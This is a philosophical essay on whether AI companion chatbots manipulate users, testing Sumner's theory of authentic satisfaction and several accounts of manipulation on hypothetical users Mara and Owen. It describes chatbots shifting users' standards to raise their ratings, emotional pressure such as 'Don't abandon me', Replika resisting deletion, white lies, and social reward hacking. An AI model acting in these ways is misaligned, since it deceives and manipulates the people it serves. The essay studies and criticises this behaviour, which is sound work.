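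Plant's main objection is that life satisfaction makes wellbeing depend too much on whim, as when a philosopher suddenly decides that only being King of England matters. If people are the final authorities on how their lives are going, they can have perfect lives just by deciding that they do, without finding a better job or falling in love. Plant says it is no defence that people rarely do this, because if the theory were true they all should. In an earlier version of *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, he reports that he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is right.

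Sumner's conditions allow Plant to be satisfied with his life because Paris is the capital of France. He would be well informed, and nobody would have manipulated him.

The natural reply is that he doesn't really believe that his life depends on Paris. Plant answers with the example of a gay man who grew up in a strict religious family and can't stop believing that his relationships are wrong, though he wishes he could. If only sincere beliefs count, this man's life goes badly because of a belief he doesn't want. If he can overrule that belief, people can apparently choose whatever standards they like.

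Sumner has an answer to this case. The man feels alienated from the belief and might well have resisted it if he had seen how he was acquiring it, so it would probably fail Christman's test. Sumner can reject a standard that someone else instilled without letting people adopt new ones on a whim. But on his view, a person who sincerely and freely came to care only about Paris would still have a perfect life, and many people will find that hard to accept.

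Plant's other objection is that dogs and babies can't evaluate their lives as a whole, so if wellbeing consists in that evaluation, setting fire to a dog doesn't make it worse off. Sumner's exception for animals and small children avoids this result. Plant replies that if pleasure is good for a dog without any such evaluation, it is strange to deny the same for adults. And if pleasure is good for adults regardless of how they evaluate their lives, they no longer have the final say about their own wellbeing.

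Plant still thinks life satisfaction surveys are useful while researchers look for something better. The surveys take about half a minute, whereas a detailed study of how people felt during the previous day can take 40 minutes.

### What this would mean for Mara

A hedonist would treat the false belief case as a success while it lasts. Mara feels loved, and on this view it makes no difference to her wellbeing that she is wrong. The obvious worry is that she will find out.

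Suppose her rating is a rough guide to how she feels, and that discovering the truth would leave her at 2 for the rest of the year. If the illusion lasts for a fraction d of the year, her average is

7.6d + 2(1 − d) = 2 + 5.6d

Real help gives her 6.8. The illusion does better only if d is more than about 0.86, which means it has to last roughly 45 weeks. To do better than no chatbot, which leaves her at 2.6, the illusion needs to last only about six weeks. The numbers are invented, and they assume that each change is immediate. But they show that fragility is a good argument for helping Mara when help is possible, and a much weaker argument against deceiving her when it isn't.

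Hedonists who think that morality includes more than wellbeing can also object that deceiving people is wrong even when it benefits them. Those who think that only wellbeing matters have to point to the consequences of the deception, for example that people would stop trusting good news from chatbots.

Neither objection applies so easily to shifted standards. Mara already knows that she has no friends, so she has no painful discovery to make, and the chatbot may never have said anything false. A hedonist would count her pleasant evenings and her relief at no longer minding the loneliness, but would ignore the rest of the rise in her rating. Someone who takes every rating at face value would have to welcome the whole 5.0-point rise. Plant notes that such a person should be excited about simply encouraging people to rate their current lives as perfect, which would be cheaper than making them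 richer or healthier.

The hedonist can still say that Mara would have been happier with a choir and a few friends. If she has no such alternative, her situation is closer to De Brigard's prison case than to his Monaco case, and most people chose the machine over prison. But they knew what they were choosing, while a chatbot that misleads Mara doesn't give her that choice.

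## The view that informed, autonomous satisfaction is not enough

Hedonists think Sumner excludes satisfaction that ought to count, but other philosophers think he includes too much. They argue that someone can know the relevant facts, hold values that are truly their own, and still be a poor judge of how their life is going.

People's circumstances and psychology limit what they can see in their own lives, which Hawkins calls the horizon problem. Sumner's theory allows a person's judgement to be corrected only in ways the person would accept, and Hawkins doubts that such corrections can solve the problem.

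### The trusting daughter

Her first case is a version of Sen's housewife, who eats last and thinks that is how things should be. The housewife's values don't rest on factual mistakes, so learning the facts need not change them. She might learn that a more pleasant life is incompatible with what she sees as a wife's duties, and decide to give up that life.

Christman's test is whether the woman would have resisted her values had she watched herself acquire them. Sumner hopes it will identify cases that the information requirement misses. Hawkins adds details about the woman's childhood to show why it might not. Her parents love her, but they forbid her to talk to or play with the children of a nearby minority who don't share their views about women. They send her to a special school that teaches female subservience every day and severely punishes girls who show signs of thinking independently.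 Christman and Sumner would both call this oppressive. But the girl trusts her parents and teachers, and it doesn't occur to her that a one-sided education is something to resist.

We expect the girl to object because we already believe in open inquiry. Christman assumes that nothing will stop her from resisting the bad values before they take hold, but Hawkins answers that nothing will prompt her to resist them either.

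Using both conditions together doesn't help. Her values pass Christman's test, so she keeps them, and they then determine how she interprets any new information. Hawkins concedes that some people would react as Christman expects, as Shakuntala did. But one possible exception is enough for Hawkins's argument, because Sumner is offering a theory of what wellbeing is. A rough screening test could still be useful despite a few exceptions.

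Trust also matters when Mara's standards shift. If she trusts the chatbot as the girl trusts her teachers, she could watch the whole process, find nothing wrong with it and keep her rating of 7.6. Greater trust therefore makes the test easier to pass.

Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on what the person would have minded, under which a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation. On that view, it doesn't matter whether the girl trusts her teachers. But if "covert" means hidden from her, teachers who sincerely believe in subservience and openly teach it may be hiding nothing, so her preference could pass the test.

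Hawkins also tells the story without oppressive schooling. The parents value subservience, and their daughter learns it from them as children learn most things. Her values are about as authentic as anybody's, and she still goes hungry. Widening the definition of indoctrination to cover this upbringing would mean calling it indoctrination only because it taught the wrong values, and Sumner promised not to say which values were wrong.

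### Celie and Quoyle

Hawkins thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to upbringing and not enough to psychology. One of her two examples from novels is Celie, in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, who suffers years of sexual abuse by her stepfather. He then forces her to marry a man who beats her and tells her she is stupid and ugly. Celie accepts this as her lot until she gets to know two women who don't put up with such treatment. Then she leaves, which she could have done all along.

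Celie is not satisfied with her life, and she desperately wants the beatings to stop. But she has come to believe her husband when he tells her she is stupid and talentless, so she judges her life by what such a woman can expect, and probably thinks it is less bad than it is. A theory of wellbeing has to rank bad lives as well as identify good ones. If Celie rates her life a 3 when it is a 1, she is mistaken, even though neither rating amounts to contentment.

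Quoyle, in E. Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*, grows up in an unloving family and thinks very little of himself. He marries Petal Bear, who steals from him, insults him and disappears for weeks with her lovers. He adores her and keeps hoping she will change. After her death he moves to Newfoundland with a kind aunt, finds work he is good at, makes friends and slowly gets better.

Neither Celie nor Quoyle lacks ordinary information. Celie knows that some women leave violent husbands, and Quoyle knows he could get a divorce and change the lock. Full information would include much more, such as how clever Celie is, how well she sews and how she would manage alone. Hawkins agrees that this might help. But a sense of your own worth is partly a feeling, and feelings don't always follow the facts. Talented people with a long record of success can spend years in therapy trying to think better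 of themselves. Celie might agree that other women's lives are happier and still not see such a life as better for her, because she feels unworthy of it.

Perhaps Celie's low opinion of herself isn't really hers, since her husband beat it into her. So Hawkins changes Quoyle's story to remove the abuse. In the new version he was born with a trait that psychiatrists call rejection-sensitivity, which makes rudeness, anger or being ignored hurt him more than they would hurt other people. His parents admire good-looking, assertive people. He adopts their standard to avoid their disapproval, fails to meet it because he is shy and awkward, and comes to despise himself. A child without the trait could have grown up in the same house without losing his self-esteem.

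No one has indoctrinated this Quoyle, and his attitude to himself comes partly from his own nature, so Hawkins concludes that we should hesitate to call it inauthentic. One could reply that an attitude isn't your own just because it grew out of something you were born with. Christman's later emphasis on feeling alienated from a value would probably make self-loathing inauthentic in a man who hates it and wishes he could be rid of it. It would not give us grounds to call the attitude inauthentic in a man who thinks his low opinion of himself is correct.

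### Requiring self-esteem

The obvious remedy is to add a third condition, that a person's judgement counts only if they have a reasonable sense of their own worth. Hawkins thinks Sumner can't do this without giving up what makes his theory attractive. Far fewer people would agree that self-esteem improves judgement than that information does.

It is also unclear how much self-esteem is enough. We mostly judge this by what people choose. If a man keeps going back to someone like Petal Bear, we conclude that he doesn't value himself enough, but we have already decided that going back is bad for him. To set the right level, we would first have to settle what is good for people, and Sumner wanted to leave that to them.

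The difficulty about levels of self-esteem may be less serious than Hawkins suggests. She grants that almost everyone could agree that extremely low self-esteem is bad for a person, and a condition can be useful even if its boundary is vague. The difficulty about agreement is more serious, because Sumner needs the person whose judgement he is correcting to accept the correction, and someone who is sure they are worthless may see no reason to. Telling them that most other people would accept it does little to resolve this.

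### Seeing a life from within

Subjectivists, who think that a person's good depends on their own attitudes, can reject this objection. If we think the wife's life is bad for her even though she is informed and her values are her own, we must be assuming that subservience is bad for everybody. That is an objectivist assumption, which subjectivists reject.

Hawkins answers that one might think the wife would be better off elsewhere for two reasons. The first is that freedom would improve her life even if she could never appreciate it, which is indeed an objectivist view. The second is that she would appreciate the healthier, pleasanter life herself if she were living it and held the values that go with it. Hawkins relies only on the second reason. The other life would be good for the wife "from within", although she can't see this from her current perspective.

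Hawkins would therefore keep the half of the usual subjectivist commitment that says a life can't be good for you if you could live it and find nothing good in it. But Hawkins would allow that a life can be bad for you without your being able to tell.

However, many lives look good from within to someone with suitable values. The wife approves of the life she already has. Mara, after her standards shift, rates her quiet evenings 7.6 and would defend them. If appreciation from within were all that mattered, we would have no reason to prefer one of these lives to the other.

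Hawkins says she has this intuition because the wife's values make her incapable of appreciating how bad acute suffering is. The argument therefore depends on the wife's suffering as well as her failure to appreciate it. The wife is unhealthy, exhausted and often lonely, whatever she thinks about a woman's place. So the argument weakens as a person's life becomes more comfortable. That limits its use against chatbots, because a companion that is available every evening may well have that effect.

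### Badhwar's standard

Neera Badhwar's *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being* (2014) defines wellbeing as happiness in a worthwhile life. A worthwhile life requires an understanding of its important aspects, autonomy (a disposition to think for yourself about important matters), and reality-orientation (a disposition to seek the truth about them and live accordingly). On this view, we can judge a person's life by this standard even if they don't accept it.

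These conditions resemble Sumner's, but Sumner asks how a person would react to facts they may never learn, while Badhwar asks whether the person tends to look for the facts. A woman whose satisfaction would survive any amount of information meets Sumner's information condition, even if that is because she never reconsiders anything she was taught. In *Happiness*, Badhwar objects that Sumner's theory lets even "paradigmatically inauthentic people" count as authentic.

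One of Sumner's arguments against objective standards is that a person can be a model of virtue, or develop their abilities to an extraordinary degree, and still be miserable. Badhwar replies that this shows only that virtue isn't sufficient for wellbeing, and that it might still be necessary. She seems clearly right. Her own theory also requires happiness, so she doesn't have to say that a virtuous but miserable person has wellbeing. Worthwhile things such as art and friendship form part of your wellbeing only if you enjoy them or care about them in some way.

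Sumner also asks who is supposed to decide which lives are worthwhile, and suggests philosopher kings. Badhwar answers that if there are objective standards, anyone who knows them can apply them. Telling a man that his life is going badly would usually be presumptuous, as would telling him he is a coward, but the judgement might still be true. She adds that nobody can impose autonomy, though people can set an example, try to persuade, and help create conditions in which others learn to think for themselves.

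So Sumner hasn't ruled out objective standards. Badhwar still has to show that autonomy and reality-orientation are the right ones, and for this she relies on her view that wellbeing is the highest good a person can have for themselves. Perhaps the wife does lack the highest good, but most people probably do, and many of their lives are still going fairly well. We can know what an ideal life requires without knowing whether Mara gains anything when pleasant evenings raise her rating from 2.6 to 3.4. Badhwar concedes in her book that some happiness based on illusion can be better for a person than utter misery based on truth, but a developer would want to know how much better, and when.

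### Haybron and the emotional self

Haybron (2008), in *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing*, argues that wellbeing consists in fulfilling your own nature, and that authentic happiness is part of it. He takes the word "authentic" from Sumner, but by happiness he means an emotional condition, such as being tranquil, absorbed or joyful, rather than a judgement that you are satisfied with your life as a whole.

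A review of Haybron's book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two of his examples. Henry farms because he thinks farming is noble, although he would be happier running a model railway shop. Claudia is a wealthy, stressed attorney who prefers her status to a calmer life. Both are well informed and live by their own ideals, and Haybron stipulates that no amount of reflection would change their minds. He still thinks they would be better off doing something else, because their lives don't suit their emotional natures.

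This gives a simple account of the dominated wife. She is lonely and sad, so her life doesn't suit her emotional nature, whatever she believes about the role of wives. Haybron can reach this verdict without claiming that subservience is bad for everybody, because it depends on her own nature.

He does not require people to be good either. Haybron (2007), in *Well-Being and Virtue*, imagines a Southern slaveholder with a loving family, a comfortable house and the admiration of his neighbours, who is sure of his own righteousness. Haybron finds it hard to see why the slaveholder must be worse off than an equally comfortable neighbour who wrongs nobody. The slaveholder's life is morally appalling, but that does not mean it goes badly for him.

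When we call someone's contentment false, we may mean that it isn't their own, that their life doesn't warrant it, or that they don't deserve it. The slaveholder's comfortable life warrants his contentment, but he doesn't deserve it. The dominated wife deserves to be content, and her contentment may be her own, but her life of hunger and loneliness doesn't warrant it. Sumner meant his conditions to establish whether contentment is the person's own, not whether they deserve it. Hawkins' cases suggest that the conditions don't establish whether the person's life warrants it either.

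Haybron's view has trouble with people who are naturally inclined to misery. According to the reviewer, some naturally depressed people live in ways that suit their nature by seeking out gloomy places and company, and Haybron notes that some become anxious when antidepressants lift their mood and so stop taking them. The reviewer suggests Haybron must add that fulfilling your nature makes you happy only if your nature allows happiness at all. The rejection-sensitive Quoyle is an easier case for Haybron's view, because a man who feels every slight needs kind company more than most people do, and the original Quoyle does much better once he has some.

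### Too subjective, or not subjective enough

Bognar argues that Sumner's subjectivism is extreme rather than moderate, and he also rejects Sumner's general argument that welfare has to be subjective. Sumner could be open to the first charge because both of his conditions depend on the person's own attitudes. A falsehood matters only if the person would mind it, and an upbringing is suspect only if the person would have resisted it.

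The reviewer of *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* objects to Sumner and Haybron's shared idea that a person's contentment must be authentic to be really their own. If a woman defers to her husband about everything and likes her life, her liking is as much her own response as an independent woman's would be. The same goes for someone who prefers to remain ignorant about large parts of their life. The reviewer asks why either person's contentment should count for less. The reviewer suspects that Sumner and Haybron are assuming a picture of a normal, healthy human being, and points out that Haybron requires a life "with all the richness of an ordinary human life". Including that picture in the theory makes it harder to exclude the idea that wellbeing consists in living an excellent human life.

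Both complaints can be fair, depending on how we read Sumner's conditions. If autonomy means only that the person wouldn't have objected, the trusting daughter meets the condition and Bognar's charge looks right. If autonomy requires more, so that she could lack it without ever objecting, Sumner needs a standard that she hasn't endorsed. Hawkins' dispute over self-esteem depends on the same choice, and it is hard to see how Sumner could avoid making it.

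### A contented user who expects little

Suppose a user, Owen, has as few friends as Mara and weighs friendship and comfort as she does. Nobody has mistreated him. For as long as he can remember, he has thought that someone like him can't expect much from other people.

By Mara's standard, Owen's friendships are worth 2 out of 10. But Owen thinks the best he could hope for is 2.5, so he gives them 10 × 2/2.5 = 8. With a comfort score of 5, he rates his life 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. Then he starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. His comfort rises to 9, and his rating of his life rises to 8.2.

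| Owen's life | Friendship | Comfort | Rated by his present standard | Rated by Mara's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 2 | 5 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| With the chatbot | 2 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| With good friends | 7 | 6 | 9.2 | 6.8 |

In the last row, Owen's friendships are better than anything he had hoped for, so he gives them the full 10.

Suppose Owen's rating meets both of Sumner's conditions. He knows the chatbot is a program. Acquaintances have told him they would like to see more of him, and he believes them, but he feels the same about himself as before. If learning this had changed his rating, the rating would have failed the information condition. His low expectations come from his temperament, not from the chatbot, and he thinks they are realistic.

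If the question is whether the chatbot manipulated him, clearing it is correct. It made his evenings nicer, which raised his rating by 0.8, as much as comfort alone raised Mara's. The other 4.8 points, between 3.4 and 8.2, come from expectations he had before he used it. Blaming the chatbot for those points would mean blaming a good novel or an affectionate dog as well.

But 8.2 is hard to defend as an estimate of how well his life is going. Both standards rank good friends above the chatbot. Yet if Owen made friends, he would probably come to expect more of people, as Quoyle did in Newfoundland, and then his rating would fall from 8.2 to 6.8. Someone who went by his rating would conclude that making friends had harmed him. The information and autonomy conditions don't prevent this, because both ratings could be informed and autonomous when he gives them.

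Sumner could answer that some people really are content with little company. A hermit with two distant friends may correctly rate his life 8.2, and Sumner wanted to protect people like him from outsiders who insist that they must be lonely. So we need to know how Owen differs from the hermit.

For Haybron it would be Owen's emotional condition. The reviewer describes another of his examples, Tom, a recently divorced man who is cheerful on holiday with an old friend but twice bursts into tears for no apparent reason. Haybron doesn't count Tom as really happy. If Owen is cheerful while he is chatting but low for much of the rest of the day, his 8.2 is misleading in the same way. Hawkins would ask whether Owen would value a life with friends once he was living it. The hermit would presumably find such a life tiring. Badhwar would ask whether Owen has honestly looked into what other people could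 offer him, or has only assumed the answer.

If Owen is lonely, all of them have grounds for saying that he is worse off than he thinks. The case is harder if he isn't. He might never cry for no reason, might have thought carefully about the matter, and might still have enjoyed friends if he had made some. Hawkins could say that he is missing something he would value, but she could no longer point to any suffering that he overlooks because of his values. Anyone who insists that his life is going badly, and not just less well than it might, has to hold that friendship is good for people whether or not they miss it. Sumner would disagree, and here his answer seems at least as reasonable as his critics'.

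## The view that the influence should be judged, not the satisfaction

Owen's chatbot treated him well, but his rating of 8.2 is hard to trust. Conversely, a chatbot could trick Mara and still leave her with satisfaction that meets both of Sumner's conditions. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore treat manipulation as a matter of how someone influenced a person. On this view, we should look at the conversations, not at how contented people are afterwards, to find out whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

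Most medical ethicists believe that manipulation undermines a patient's consent to treatment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A surgeon who tricks a patient into an operation has wronged him, even if the operation goes well and the patient is happy with the result.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late. If she offers overtime pay, she is persuading them. If she credibly threatens to fire them, she is coercing them, but they still know why they are staying. If she threatens to fire them but has no power to do so, she is manipulating them, because they misunderstand their situation.

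Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. But Susser and colleagues think the only strict requirement for manipulation is that the influence is hidden. Manipulators don't have to say anything false or leave the victim worse off. Suppose you love martinis, worry about your weight and agree that you shouldn't drink tonight. Your friends secretly arrange for you to see true articles about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues think your friends have manipulated you, although you made the better choice. Friends who openly tempt you with martinis haven't manipulated you, because you can see what they are doing and decide how to respond.

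In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues explain why the outcome matters so little to them. They think online manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what must be out in the open. If a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers can guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead.

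Mara is in a similar position when her standards shift. She presumably assumes that she gets messages playing down friendship because of things she has said. If she gets them because earlier users gave higher ratings after such messages, she is wrong about why she is reading them, and the influence could be hidden from her even though she can read every word.

However, Susser and colleagues also think that somebody must intend the influence to be hidden. They argue that people expect accidents to affect them, and don't feel like puppets when they learn that one has. Mara's chatbot might have picked up its theme in training without anyone wanting it to, in which case her case looks like an accident.

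Susser and colleagues' idea of a manipulative practice helps a little. Someone has manipulated you only if the attempt worked, just as someone has deceived you only if you believed them. Since it is often impossible to check whether an attempt worked, the idea covers strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A developer who rewards a chatbot for its users' ratings, knowing what such training can produce, might be using such a strategy without wanting to manipulate anybody.

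### Nagging and bad reasons

The obvious objection to the hidden influence account is that some manipulation, such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, is easy to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that if you can't resist a guilt trip, the other person has coerced you, and if you can resist it but don't, you have acted on bad reasons.

Some chatbots do openly pressure people. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, collects examples from people in romantic relationships with AI, from the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and from the researchers' own test conversations on Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters. One user said that her companion would suddenly write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of cheerful chats. When she asked for a different reply, she felt bad for having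 ignored what it said.

Hiniker and colleagues count that plea as a deceptive pattern even though nothing about it is hidden. They define these patterns as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that the user acts in the product's interests rather than their own. This definition centers on the conflict of interests rather than on secrecy.

Another participant told her AI boyfriend that she gives up easily. The chatbot replied that giving up wasn't weakness but "taking responsibility for yourself", and she came to agree. Her case shows that such shifts in standards happen, but we can't infer from it how often, because the researchers were collecting examples.

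The encyclopedia entry describes another family of accounts, on which manipulation bypasses or damages a person's reasoning. Literal bypassing would cover little besides hypnosis and the mostly mythical powers of subliminal advertising, but if bypassing means any influence that isn't strictly rational, it includes dressing up for a job interview. The philosopher Massimo Renzo looks for something in between. He thinks that manipulators use our ability to respond to reasons to make us respond badly to them, so that we may do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

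Moti Gorin's version is easier to apply to a chatbot. He thinks manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. There are sometimes good reasons to give up, so the AI boyfriend's reply might have been sensible advice. To find out, a tester could tell the chatbot that she never gives up on anything. If it praises that just as warmly, its praise isn't tracking reasons. This doesn't show that the failure is deliberate, which is again the hard part to establish.

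Robert Noggle holds that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, for example by making them feel guilt they don't deserve. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this approach influencer-centred because it starts from what the influencer intends. Noggle originally meant the ideals that the influencer accepts, but it is unclear which ideals, if any, a chatbot accepts. Other philosophers use objective ideals instead. To apply their version to Mara, we have to decide whether caring less about friendship is a mistake, and Sumner wanted to leave that to her. So judging the influence can still require us to judge her values.

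### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe four things that a definition of manipulation might include, but don't settle on one definition.

**Incentive.** A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. One can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through the person. In the shifted standards case, the path is

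reply → Mara's standards → Mara's rating → reward

A system intends an action if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the action affects some objective. This distinguishes systematic manipulation from manipulation by chance.

**Covertness** is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that if people know about the influence and meaningfully assent to it, the system is persuading them, and if they know but don't assent, it is coercing them.

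**Harm.** On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it.

Intent is especially hard to establish. According to one proposal that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intended an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its goals better. Applying this definition requires knowing the system's goals and how it represents the world, and we can't simply read either from a language model. Researchers are trying to find them by studying the model's internal workings, but they haven't agreed on a method.

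Another approach is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. Suppose a developer continues training Mara's chatbot with simulated users who lower their ratings when it plays down friendship. If the chatbot stops, that is some evidence that it did so because of how this affected its ratings. But training discourages low-scoring replies in any system, so the result wouldn't show that the chatbot had planned anything.

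Incentives are easier to study because they depend on the whole training setup, including the data, which the developer chose. A developer can look for an incentive before anyone talks to the chatbot and can try to remove it, perhaps by penalising influence on users. The developer can also train the system as if its replies had no effect on certain parts of a person's state. A chatbot trained this way would have no incentive to change Mara's standards, though its replies could still change them.

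It also matters how long a system collects reward. A single reply can't get anyone addicted, but a system that learns from months of conversation has many chances to change someone gradually.

Having an incentive doesn't prove that a system manipulates people. It may lack the skill, or training may never have led it to try. A system could also manipulate people without an incentive, since chatbots learn from novels and websites full of manipulative characters and might imitate them. Some influence is welcome. Carroll and colleagues mention a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what students believe.

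Mara's case raises the same problem. A chatbot that helps her find a choir also raises its reward by changing her beliefs about choirs, and perhaps about herself. Removing every path to reward that runs through her beliefs would therefore remove the help too. The developer has to decide which changes are acceptable, and can't do that from the incentives alone.

If we judge the influence by whether it harms Mara, we return to the argument about wellbeing, because we need a theory of what makes someone better off. We also need a baseline. We might compare her with how she was before she used the chatbot, but people change anyway, and some changes are good. We might instead estimate how she would have changed without it, but then we have to say how she would have spent her evenings.

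### Judging the relationship instead of the reply

Harm is difficult to see in a single reply, so Kirk and colleagues want developers to study the whole relationship between a chatbot and its user. Their approach, socioaffective alignment, means aligning AI systems with human goals while accounting for how user and system influence each other socially and emotionally.

Kirk and colleagues warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions, gaining short-term reward while harming the person's long-term wellbeing. The reward might be a longer conversation or a better rating. Examples include flattery and emotional pressure to stay, as when chatbots on the companion app Replika tried to talk users out of deleting it. They think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. A victim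 can recognise a scammer and take precautions, but this influence builds up gradually from ordinary chat.

They describe three dilemmas for anybody designing such a system:

- **Present and future selves.** Should a chatbot give people what they want now, or challenge them if that would be better for them later? It could deliberately make help harder to get so that users keep up their own skills, for instance.
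- **Self and system.** How can people's choices remain their own when the chatbot keeps shaping the preferences behind them? Kirk and colleagues admit that it is hard to distinguish legitimate change from undue influence.
- **Chatbots and other people.** An AI companion can relieve loneliness, but it may also make people less able to cope with compromise and conflict. Lonely people tend to become more attached to chatbots, so the reliance could feed on itself.

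Kirk and colleagues use a psychological theory of three basic needs to decide what a good relationship should provide. People need competence (a sense of mastering things), autonomy (making choices that are really their own) and relatedness (feeling that they belong and are connected to others). Each dilemma roughly matches one need.

On this theory, Kirk and colleagues can say that if Owen lacks relatedness, his life is missing something even though he is satisfied with it. But a hermit who is happy with two distant friends might reasonably say that he has all the connection he needs. The theory also doesn't settle Mara's comfort case, because Kirk and colleagues accept that a companion may meet the need for relatedness in some ways.

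They therefore propose judging both the influence and its results. They also want systems to help users recognise patterns in the relationship that the users wouldn't endorse if they knew about them. This is close to Christman's test of autonomy, except that he asks what people would have resisted at the time.

### What EU law forbids

European lawmakers also combined the influence with its results. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act makes it illegal to sell, supply or use certain manipulative AI systems. Several things must be true of the system:

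1. It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the words of *Article 5*.
2. Its objective or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
3. It does this by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, the person takes a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken", a phrase in the provisional text that Algolia's *Article 5* reproduces.
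5. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, as the law firm Wiggin notes in its summary.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains that under these guidelines a practice is prohibited only if it meets every condition of a ban. It adds that the bans were mandatory even before national authorities were in place to supervise them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, on an independent website about the Act.

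The word "purposefully" brings back the problem of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, suggests interpreting it through incentives, intent and covertness. A system that manipulated someone by chance would then be treated differently from one that did so systematically. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. This reading fits the phrase "objective or effect" better and makes the law more useful against unplanned behaviour.

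The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* discuss a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. The Commission expects its provider to take precautions before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards and user control. An exemption lets developers experiment with manipulative techniques during research and development, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A company could train a chatbot on simulated users and discover that it manipulates them without breaking the ban, but it couldn't then release the chatbot unchanged if the ban's conditions were met.

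Mara's false belief shows how much depends on the harm condition. Suppose the chatbot's deceptive replies lead her to stop looking for friends, a decision based on bad information that she wouldn't otherwise have made. By her own rating, her life improved from 2.6 to 7.6. If we correct her rating as Sumner would, she is at 2.8, still slightly above where she started. But if she would have found the choir without the chatbot and reached 6.8, she is 4 points worse off than she would have been. A regulator would need to choose both a measure of wellbeing and a comparison before deciding whether the harm was significant.

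### Where the two tests disagree

Suppose Mara finds a lump and keeps putting off seeing a doctor. Her chatbot's developer has told it to use white lies when a user's health is at stake. The chatbot tells her, falsely, that free check-ups at the clinic end on Friday. She goes, the doctor finds a cancer early, and a year later she rates her life 7. When she then learns about the lie, she is annoyed for an afternoon but still rates her life 7.

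Mara's satisfaction is authentic in Sumner's sense, since learning the truth hasn't changed her evaluation of her life and her standards are the same as before. But the chatbot manipulated her. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation may sometimes be justified, for example to save a kidnapping victim, but they think it still does harm that we must weigh against the benefit. If the lie had hurt Mara so much that she rated her life lower, her earlier satisfaction would have failed the information condition. So Sumner's test detects manipulation only if the person minds it enough to lower her rating.

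Now suppose Mara shows the chatbot an ambiguous message from her sister, whom she hasn't spoken to for years. The chatbot says it can't be sure but thinks her sister has forgiven her. Mara is happier for months. In fact, her sister was only being polite. Nobody has manipulated Mara, but her satisfaction is not informed.

It can be hard to tell whether a trained system's mistake is honest. If users like hopeful readings, training may have made hopeful mistakes more common, and one conversation can't show whether it did. But suppose a tester gives the chatbot 200 ambiguous messages, half friendlier than they look and half colder, and it misreads 40. The mistakes look honest if 20 are too hopeful and 20 too gloomy, but probably aren't if 36 are too hopeful.

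| Case | Did the chatbot manipulate her, by Susser and colleagues' definition? | Is her satisfaction authentic, by Sumner's? |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted standards | Yes, if someone intended to hide why the subject kept coming up | Depends on whether she would have resisted |
| Comfort | No | Yes |
| Lie about the clinic | Yes | Yes, if the lie wouldn't change her rating |
| Honest mistake about her sister | No | No |

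The influence test is better for deciding what to forbid and whom to blame. A reviewer can apply it to a transcript without waiting a year to see how Mara's life turns out. It also allows for her being content with quiet evenings if nobody tricked her into it. Authenticity is a poor guide to blame, since the deceived businessman's satisfaction would fail Sumner's test whether his wife lied to him or he misunderstood her.

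Sumner's test is better for finding out whether people are better off. Suppose a developer wants to compare a chatbot that keeps Mara company with one that helps her make friends. Both pass the influence test, but her authentic rating is 3.4 with the first and 6.8 with the second. A chatbot that refused to talk about anything personal would also pass the influence test but do nothing for her. However, a developer who cared only about authentic satisfaction could let its chatbot lie to anyone who would forgive the lie afterwards.

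## Which of a person's judgements should decide when their values change

Whether Mara would forgive a lie depends on what she values by the time she learns about it. One of Sumner's conditions concerns what a person would say if she knew more, and the other what she would say if she had seen how her values formed. But months of conversation can change her values and therefore her answers, so a theory that defers to her judgement has to specify which of her judgements counts.

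Sumner deliberately leaves open which judgement should decide, because he thinks it is up to us how we reassess our lives in retrospect. This is fairly harmless in the case of the deceived businessman, who would learn the truth once and give one verdict.

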